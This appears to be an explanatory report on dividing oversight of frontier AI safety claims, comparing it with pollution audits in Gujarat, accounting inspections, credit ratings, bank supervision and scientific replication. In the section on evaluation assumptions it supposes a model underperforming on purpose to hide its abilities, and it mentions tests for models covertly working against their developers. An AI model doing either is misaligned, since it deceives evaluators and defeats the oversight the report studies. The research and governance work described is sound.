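# Independent evaluation and challenge of AI safety claims: how oversight can be divided among several bodies

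## What it takes to check an AI safety claim from outside

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models of the day or ones close to them, regularly publish statements about how dangerous their systems are and how well they contain the dangers. A safety claim is a statement that a system lacks some dangerous property or that a risk is below a stated level. Government institutes and nonprofit laboratories check these claims by testing the models, reviewers write critiques of a company's argument, and researchers or employees sometimes dispute a claim without being invited to.

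Outside evaluation of AI safety claims is a young practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed it as of December 2025 and found that companies took part voluntarily and that most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Deeper access came through private contracts whose terms were rarely public. Two recurring questions are which body should do which part of the work and whether any company, university or regulator should have the final say.

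### The parts of a claim

The claim "this model poses very low risk of helping someone build a biological weapon" involves a threat, evidence, assumptions, a threshold and a conclusion, and an outsider needs something different to check each of them. Real claims have the same parts. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote an external review of that argument.

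The threat model describes who would do the harm and by what route. To check it, an outsider needs the company's list of routes and a biologist who can see what the list leaves out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, think evaluators might manage a complete list for human misuse, provided they can find every route that an attacker could find. This is hardest when the attackers have a state's backing. Companies also leave some details of biological threats out of their public reports because those details would help an attacker, so the outsider usually needs confidential access before starting.

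The evidence for a safety claim might be a model's score on a set of questions about laboratory procedures. Repeating the test requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that repeating a test often reveals errors in the original or scores that swing with small changes in wording. Evaluators also need a version of the model with few safeguards, since refusals reveal little about the model's knowledge, and enough time to test it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

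The assumptions connect the test to the world, and companies often leave them unstated. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set out the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators list the threats, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to do the proxy tasks, and trigger some restriction if it succeeds. If the model fails, the company infers that it is safe. Besides a complete list of threats, that inference needs two things to be true:

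- The proxy is valid. Success at the proxy task has to be necessary for success at the real one, so that a model which fails the first cannot do the second. If there is a way to the weapon that skips the laboratory step in the test, a low score proves nothing.
- The evaluators drew out everything the model can do. For misuse this may be achievable if evaluators get more than attackers will have, such as the right to retrain the model, while the public can only send it monitored queries. For a model that might cause harm on its own initiative there is no human attacker to compare it with. The evaluators must find the true limit of its abilities, and the model might underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption in that case.

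Claims about future models take more to check than claims about existing ones. A company that plans to stop when it sees warning signs assumes that the signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for testers to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for establishing either assumption.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation should require developers to publish their assumptions and justify each one, withholding only what would help an attacker, and that outside experts should assess the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, development should stop. One can accept the requirements for publication and review without accepting the stopping rule. Publishing a list takes little effort and gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. The stopping rule is much more demanding. By Barnett and Thiergart's own account, nobody can currently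 justify several of the assumptions, so the rule would halt work on high-risk systems almost immediately.

The threshold is "very low", with no number given. An outsider needs to know what level the company had in mind, whether it set that level before the results came in, and how close the results were to it. Tests with results near that level are most worth repeating. How much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, and a biologist has no more authority on that than anyone else.

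Finally, a reviewer has to check the reasoning that leads to the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum lists the faults that reviewers commonly find: treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, picking the favourable data, arguing in a circle, and assuming that attackers will not try simple tricks. To find such faults, a reviewer needs the whole argument and someone to question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. However, documents describe the safeguards that a company designed, which may differ from the ones actually running.

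### Kinds of check

Four terms for this work are easy to confuse. An evaluation is a test or study that produces evidence about what a system can do or tends to do. In an audit, an outside body with access to non-public information checks claims or practices against a stated standard. An external review is an outsider's written critique of the developer's own evidence and argument, and may involve no new tests. Contestation is a challenge, formal or informal, that the author of the claim or a decision-maker has to answer. A hostile blog post that everyone may ignore is criticism, but it becomes contestation if someone is required to respond.

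The line between a review and an audit is not sharp. Brundage and colleagues count one of METR's reviews of an Anthropic risk report among the first real audits, and place it at the lowest of the four assurance levels they propose.

Writers also sort checks by who does them, but they define the terms differently. In a first-party check, a company checks its own products. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "second party" for a contractual partner of the company, or someone that partner hires, such as a public agency that tests software it is about to buy. Its "third party" is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses "second party" for the developer's own contractors, including the big accounting firms, and "third party" only for auditors that have no contract with the developer. An independent evaluator that a developer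 hires to audit it is therefore a third party under the 2022 definition but a second party under the 2024 one.

It is safer to ask directly whether an evaluator is independent of the company it evaluates in money, ownership, choice of methods, conclusions and publication. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators, sets minimum requirements for evaluators who work inside companies: no ownership or control by a frontier AI company, no other significant business with it, and no payment that depends on the findings.

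### Six functions

Checking a claim involves six jobs, which one body or several can do.

- Producing evidence. The company's staff run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models before release, and Apollo Research, a laboratory that specialises in deceptive behaviour, looks for signs that a model would covertly work against its developers.
- Examining evidence. METR's review of the Anthropic report is an example. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI agents, agreed in November 2026 to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
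- Reporting. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks for enough detail that readers can judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and other evaluators can, where feasible, repeat it.
- Objecting. Somebody has to be free to say that the evidence or the reasoning is wrong, and to say it where it counts.
- Deciding. Someone releases the model, delays it or forbids it. Customers and insurers make smaller decisions on the same evidence.
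- Checking the checkers. In accounting, government-backed bodies inspect the auditors: the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States and the Financial Reporting Council in Britain, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes.

A frontier AI company that tests its own model, writes the public report and decides on the release holds three of the six jobs. An outsider who joins the company's testing team as a specialist adds skill to the testing but does not provide an outside check. The important facts about any arrangement are who chooses the examiner, who pays, what the examiner may see, who controls publication, who can object and who decides.

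### The case against a single final authority

The argument against giving one trusted body all six jobs, or even just the final say on them, has four premises.

Every body that could check a safety claim has a conflict of interest. A developer judges whether its model is safe while competing on capability, speed and market share. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. They also worry that governments might open investigations for political reasons.

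Outsiders can be captured, meaning that they come to depend on the body they examine. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, though NPR reports that it takes no other payment from them or their employees. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the evaluators' own independence standard cannot remove the leverage that comes from controlling future access, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report this year may be refused access next year.

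Expertise is also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum says the field is short of people with technical knowledge of both AI and either biology or computer security. Brundage and colleagues say most governments struggle to build and keep such expertise, and conclude that private bodies should do most of the auditing under public supervision. Several of them work for organisations that would get this work, which is a reason to read their conclusion with some care, though the shortage of experts is real.

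The members of a single body share blind spots. Close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts and explain away warnings, and a team that uses one set of methods will keep missing the problems those methods can't detect.

If all this is right, whichever body has the final say will make mistakes that no one can correct. Several bodies would do better only if their mistakes differed, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced funders and careers across the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum and repeatedly found the same people and charities, many of them tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the work on AI risk. One METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Such ties do not show that any finding was wrong, and Bak-Coleman does not claim that they do. But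 evaluators who share funders, colleagues and concerns may well overlook the same things.

### Objections to dividing it

The most obvious objection to outside checks is that they are expensive, since repeating a company's tests takes computing power and scarce experts. If only some companies submit to them, the careful ones pay for checks that their rivals avoid. Evaluators also have to choose what to examine, and three reviewers with four days each may learn less than one with twelve.

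More reviewers also means more chances of a leak. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company ordinarily keeps the architecture of its models even from evaluators working inside its offices, because they may also work for other companies. Dividing the work can help, since each reviewer can see only the part they need, but then nobody outside sees the whole.

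Dividing oversight can also leave nobody responsible. If five bodies look at a model, each may assume that another one checked the difficult part, and after an accident each can blame the others. The solution is to have several bodies examine the claims and raise objections, but name one decision-maker, who must give reasons and whose decision can still be challenged. Someone always has to decide, and the argument above is only against decisions that nobody can reopen.

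The most serious objection to having several evaluators is that a company will be tempted to pick the most lenient one, and competition between evaluators then makes all of them more lenient. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". Adding evaluators doesn't help as long as the company chooses among them. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms and disclosure of financial ties. Having someone other than the company choose or pay the evaluator would go further.

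### How much three reviewers add

The chance that several reviewers all miss a flaw depends on whether they share blind spots. Suppose a safety claim contains a flaw and three reviewers examine it, each of whom misses such a flaw 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study of AI evaluators.

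Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a blind spot that all three reviewers share. In 20% of cases none of them sees the flaw, and in the other 80% each misses it independently with probability 0.125, so each still misses 30% overall (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125). All three then miss the flaw about 20% of the time (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³). A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly change that figure, but replacing one of the three with an equally fallible reviewer whose errors are independent of the others' would lower it to about 6%.

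Reviewers also raise false alarms. If each of the three wrongly objects to a sound claim 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will object to a sound claim 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The result depends on what the decision-maker does when the reviewers disagree, which will happen often.

| Objections needed to block a claim | Flawed claim passes, independent errors | Flawed claim passes, shared blind spot | Sound claim blocked |
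|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.7% | 20.2% | 27.1% |
| Two | 21.6% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| Three | 65.7% | 46.4% | 0.1% |

Letting any one reviewer block a claim catches the most flaws, but it also blocks many sound claims. If one claim in ten has a flaw and reviewers' errors are independent, about seven in ten of the blocked claims are sound. A majority vote lets nearly all the sound claims through but loses most of the benefit of having three reviewers, since it misses a flaw about 22% of the time, against 30% for a single reviewer. A third option is to require the company to answer any objection in public before the decision-maker rules, without letting a single objection block the claim. A false alarm then leads to a reply and perhaps a few more days of testing. For this to work, reviewers must be free to publish their disagreements. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to let evaluators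 share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's own staff.

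## Paying and checking auditors in finance and pollution control

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on whether auditors are more honest when the company they audit neither chooses nor pays them. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, to change the terms of auditing for half of a group of industrial plants, leaving the terms for the other half unchanged. Efforts to keep auditors, credit raters and bank examiners honest go back further in finance, but nobody has run a comparable experiment there.

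### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the old system, each plant hired a certified audit firm, negotiated the fee and paid it. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the board could strip a firm of its certificate for false reporting, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

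Hardly anyone involved trusted the audit results. Plants that stayed in the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Plants could look for a lenient auditor, and auditors known to be lenient got more work. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

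The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw placed 233 of them under new terms and left 240 under the old ones. The new terms had these elements:

- Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each plant by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund and a fixed fee. Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit from a pool of money raised for the study. That covered the average cost of the work with a small margin, and the plant could not raise or lower it.
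- Back-checks. A back-check is a second, independent measurement made to test the first auditor's report. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- Pay for accuracy, from the second year. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

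Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 84.5% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 55.7% of the back-check readings were. So about 29% of the auditors' readings were false reports of compliance. Under the new terms that share was 23 percentage points lower, at about 5%.

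The false readings clustered just under the limit. For airborne dust, auditors in the old system reported 73% of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59% of all back-checks were over the limit. The new terms reduced the clustering but did not end it. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

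The same audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, so the reform did not simply attract more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of terms at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group polluted less than plants in the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the overall effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme 1%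 of readings reduces it to 0.11.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts and most of them stayed over it. These plants responded to honest reports because they expected the board to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

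Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each one contributed. Testing each change separately would have required its own group of plants, and 473 plants were too few. The changes also depend on one another. If the fee rises but there are no back-checks, an auditor can keep the extra money or hand it back to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors can still win business through a reputation for leniency, even when their work is back-checked. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

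The evidence on individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other plants, just as pay for accuracy began. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so other factors may explain these results.

A frontier AI company and its evaluators could adopt most of the package, but back-checks would be the hardest part to copy. A second laboratory can rerun a test and catch a careless or invented score, but a conclusion of "very low risk" rests on judgement as well as measurements, so the laboratory cannot check it the way a college can remeasure dust in a chimney. Assignments might also have to last longer, since Duflo and colleagues suggest that terms of more than a year may work better where an auditor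 must spend time learning a client's affairs.

The experiment changed policy. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, Gujarat introduced software in 2015 that assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that also call for random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not require back-checks, and some clauses still refer to audits that a company assigns itself. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report is final, so that clause gives an auditor no standing to insist on a finding that an inspector missed.

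### Company auditors after Enron

Publicly traded companies must still pay an outside firm to audit their accounts, which is the arrangement that Gujarat changed. After the collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had concealed debts and inflated its profits, Congress tried to make this arrangement safer without replacing it.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, and it also sold Enron other services. For 2000, Enron disclosed fees to Andersen of $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Andersen's consulting fees as a reason for AI companies to pay assessors through a common fund. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and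 in early 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work. Enron went bankrupt that December.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and internal auditing. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are being audited, must hire the auditor, set its fee and approve any other permitted work. If certain members of a firm's audit team take a senior finance post at a company they audited, the firm may not audit that company for a year.

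The act also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to someone else after five years, but it does not require the company to change audit firms. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, had testified for mandatory firm rotation, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt it. A new partner from the same firm brings a fresh view, but the firm still wants to keep the client. A new firm has less reason to defend past mistakes, but it may miss things while it learns the company's books. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases.

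These rules deal with the consulting fees better than with the audit fee. Even if Andersen had sold no consulting, it would still have had a $25 million account to lose. Independent directors are a better choice of client than the chief financial officer, but they still sit on the audited company's board and have their own reasons to avoid a scandal.

### Inspecting the auditors

The act therefore created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, supervised by the SEC, that registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes misconduct. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

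The PCAOB's inspectors choose a sample of audits, mostly by risk, and examine the auditor's files. Unlike the back-checks in Gujarat, these inspections do not usually repeat the audit. If an auditor accepted a company's estimate of its inventory without testing it, the inspector will record a deficiency even if the estimate was right. The main published figure is the share of inspected audits in which the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion when it signed. As the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte, such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were materially wrong.

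*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms. The first four, known as the Big Four, audit the companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
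| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a deficiency rate of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a higher rate for audits of brokerage firms, 66% in 2025. Because inspectors mostly look for risky audits, none of these figures estimates how often a typical audit falls short. They are still high, given that auditors know an inspector may read their files.

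The sudden improvement among the Big Four could reflect better audits or more lenient inspections. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that inspectors became more lenient. It calculates that chance alone would produce so large a fall in the combined deficiency rate about once in 14,000 times, and that the recent trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, about twice the published one. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't distinguish better audits from more lenient inspectors or a change in which audits were inspected.

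The confidential process through which firms contest their inspection results adds to the suspicion. A firm has 30 days to object to a draft of its report, and the board can change the findings in response. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the final report before publication. CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that the four reports for 2024 shared one date, while those for 2025 are dated from May 21 to July 22, 2026, EY's being the latest. It says the most likely reason is that one or more firms persuaded the board to intervene, but describes this as speculation.

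Some evidence points the other way. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reported better results before the present board took office. It also gives Big Four rates of 12% for 2020 and 16% for 2021, so low figures are not new, although a fall from 20% to 8% in one year is steep. Outsiders can't tell which view is right, because nobody may publish the drafts and the objections. Audit firms can challenge a finding, but investors can't challenge the board for dropping a sound one, because they don't know it existed. A company's audit committee is better placed, since its members can ask their own auditor for the draft.

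The law also forbids the PCAOB to publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, as the board notes in its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems, but when they do, investors don't learn which firms had them.

### The board in 2026

Neither audit firms nor the companies they audit choose the inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is funded mainly by a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so no client can punish an inspector by withholding payment. The SEC can still put pressure on the board, because it appoints the board's members and approves its budget each year.

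In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, knows auditing in detail because he worked for forty years, until 2019, at EY, one of the firms the board inspects (SEC, 2026). There is no public evidence that he intervened in EY's report.

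Other parts of the board are shrinking or under review. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 auditing cases that the board concluded in 2025 before its previous chair left in July, and five afterwards. The SEC is setting up its own group to investigate auditors, and enforcement may be moving there, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The board has also asked for public comment on changes to its inspections and inspection reports, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

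Some of these changes may be sensible. The SEC says it wants good oversight at a lower cost, and Logothetis is trying to make the inspection of brokerage auditors permanent. But the board's independence from the accounting firms did not protect it from the SEC, which controls its budget and appointments. An inspector of AI evaluators would have the same weakness if a single agency could replace its leaders and cut its funds.

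### Credit ratings and the issuer's choice

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscription. The large agencies then began charging the issuer, the company or bank that sells the bond. One reason was that ratings had become easy to copy, so investors could use them without subscribing. Ratings also gained legal force, because regulators let banks and pension funds treat highly rated bonds as safe.

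In the years before 2008, banks packaged thousands of mortgages into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies, learn roughly what rating each would give, and pay only the one whose rating it used. This practice, called rating shopping, can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest, because the bank discards the lower ratings and investors never see them. An agency that wants the business also has a reason to loosen its standards.

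The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given the top rating that year. Falling house prices and poor statistical models explain much of the downgrading, so it does not prove on its own that the fees corrupted the ratings.

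Comparisons between raters come closer to isolating the effect of money. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex mortgage-related securities more accurately than its team that dealt with customers.

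A second rating did not reliably help. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that top-rated slices of collateralized debt obligations defaulted more often when both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated them than when only one had. If issuers had simply been shopping for the most lenient agency, the slices with two ratings should have been safer, because they had satisfied both agencies. The study found that an agency raised its ratings when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that the established agencies' ratings became less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained business.

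In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a remedy similar to the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat. Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed a board under the SEC that would choose which qualified agency gave each new structured security its initial rating. The issuer would still pay and could buy further ratings elsewhere, but it could not pick a friendlier agency for the first one.

Opponents worried that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors would mistake the board's choice of agency for a government endorsement. Franken's board could have rewarded accuracy by giving better agencies more assignments. Rewarding accuracy is harder for bond ratings than for factory pollution readings, because a back-check shows within weeks whether a reading was wrong, while a poor rating may look sound for years until the economy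 weakens.

The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, replaced the plan with a study and directed the SEC to set up an assignment system afterwards unless it found a better alternative. The SEC's staff reported in 2012, and the commission held a public discussion in 2013. Its 2014 rules barred a rating agency's sales staff from taking part in ratings and required more disclosure, but issuers still chose and paid their raters. A 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general had made the large rating agencies charge for their early reviews whether or not they won the job. An agency therefore lost less money by giving an unwelcome opinion, though the larger fee still went to the agency that the bank picked.

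### Examiners inside banks

Banks neither choose nor pay the individual examiners who supervise them. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assign permanent teams to the largest banks. Many of these examiners have worked for years in the banks' offices. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators in its offices to these examiners, though bank examiners have powers that no AI evaluator has.

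A resident examiner at a bank reads internal risk reports, sits in on meetings, questions staff and tests samples of loans. Because the work continues all year, the examiner can see how managers react when a trade goes wrong, which a short inspection would probably miss. By law, examiners may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The examiners send the bank a list of faults to correct, and their agency grades the bank from 1 (best) to 5. If the bank does not comply, the agency can order changes, impose fines or remove managers.

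The grades and reports are confidential, and the bank may not publish them. Secrecy encourages candour and avoids frightening depositors into withdrawing their money, but it also prevents academics, investors and rival experts from checking an examiner's judgement until after a failure, and perhaps not even then. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the accounting board is the only American regulator with inspection powers that must publish a report on every inspection.

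Banks can still sometimes choose their regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal status in 2007 and so moved from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which many considered more lenient and which Congress later abolished. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) measured how much the supervisor matters by studying state banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule, so that the bank cannot choose who comes next. Federal examiners lowered a bank's grade about twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners' leniency would have been hard to see if only one agency had inspected each bank.

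After the financial crisis, William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked Columbia University finance professor David Beim why its supervisors had not acted on the growing danger. Beim interviewed supervisors and senior officials there and reported in 2009 that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and that a search for consensus softened or delayed warnings. Interviewees also thought that examiners had deferred too much to the banks. Examiners relied on bank staff for information and wanted to keep relations friendly. One interviewee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

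This is good evidence of how capture can work without bribes or the promise of a future job, but weaker evidence of how common capture was or whether stationing examiners inside the bank caused it. Beim relied on interviews after a disaster, when people knew which warnings had mattered, and he had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere. Some of what he found, such as the fear of disagreeing with a superior, could happen in any office.

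Beim recommended hiring people who would question the accepted view and making it safer to disagree. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 and placed at Goldman Sachs, later claimed that little had changed. She had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors pressed her to change that finding and then fired her. In some of the discussions she secretly recorded, which journalists published in 2014, supervisors seemed reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed denied that her firing was related to her findings. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without a trial of the facts.

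Supervisors have several ways to limit capture. They move senior examiners to a different bank after some years, and a federal law bars many of them from working for a bank within a year of leading its supervision. They also run comparative reviews, in which one team examines the same subject at several banks and can notice when a resident team has started accepting something unusual. In 2010 the Federal Reserve reduced its dependence on the on-site team's judgement by giving a committee drawn from Washington and several regional reserve banks a larger role in supervising the biggest banks.

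Close supervision can still be useful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention because of their size rank within their Federal Reserve district. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans, without slower growth or lower earnings. But examiners' access does little good if their agency is slow to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had identified some of the bank's main weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them quickly enough.

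## How science tests disputed findings

Anyone may dispute a published scientific finding, and nobody has the power to rule that it is true. Journals can reject papers and funders can refuse grants, but science has no equivalent of a bank examiner, so it depends on other researchers to check findings. Psychologists realised in the 2010s that too few had done so, and their field has since produced much of the evidence about which kinds of checks are effective.

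### Peer review and replication

Before publishing a paper, a journal's editor usually sends it to two or three researchers in the same field, who advise on whether to accept it, and then the editor decides. The reviewers are unpaid and often anonymous. Authors do not pay them or make the final choice of who they are, so peer review avoids the main fault of Gujarat's old audit system. Its weakness is that reviewers see little beyond the paper, seldom inspect the raw data and almost never repeat the experiment. METR's published critiques of Anthropic's risk reports resemble peer review, although METR has seen some confidential material.

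In a replication, researchers repeat a study with new data to see whether the result holds. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. The work took 270 researchers about three years. To stop teams from hunting for weak studies, the coordinators released articles in small batches, and teams normally repeated the last experiment in an article. Each team asked the original authors for their materials and for comments on its plan, registered the plan publicly, and archived its data. A second analyst then recomputed every result.

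Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all those effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Only 35 did. Other ways of counting gave different answers:

| Test of success | Share of replications that passed |
|---|---|
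| Significant effect in the same direction | 36% |
| The replicating team's own judgement | 39% |
| Original effect lies within the replication's margin of error | 47% |
| Effect still significant when both sets of data are combined | 68% |

The last figure is inflated because it counts the original result as evidence for itself. The average effect halved, from 0.40 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

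A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. It can miss a real effect by chance, or because the replicators changed something that mattered. Researchers also can't check the result against a known answer, as they can in experiments where they plant a fault in an AI model for auditors to find.

### The argument over the count

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, used the project's own public data to argue that psychology might be in good health. They made several objections:

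- Some replications were poor copies. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.
- The benchmark was wrong. In another project, Many Labs, 36 laboratories had all repeated the same 16 studies. When Gilbert and colleagues treated each laboratory's result in turn as the original, only 65.5% of the others fell within its margin of error. By that standard, about 34 of the 100 replications would have failed even if every original finding was true.
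- One attempt per study was too few. Many Labs confirmed 85% of its findings by pooling the data from all its laboratories, but single attempts would have confirmed only 34%.
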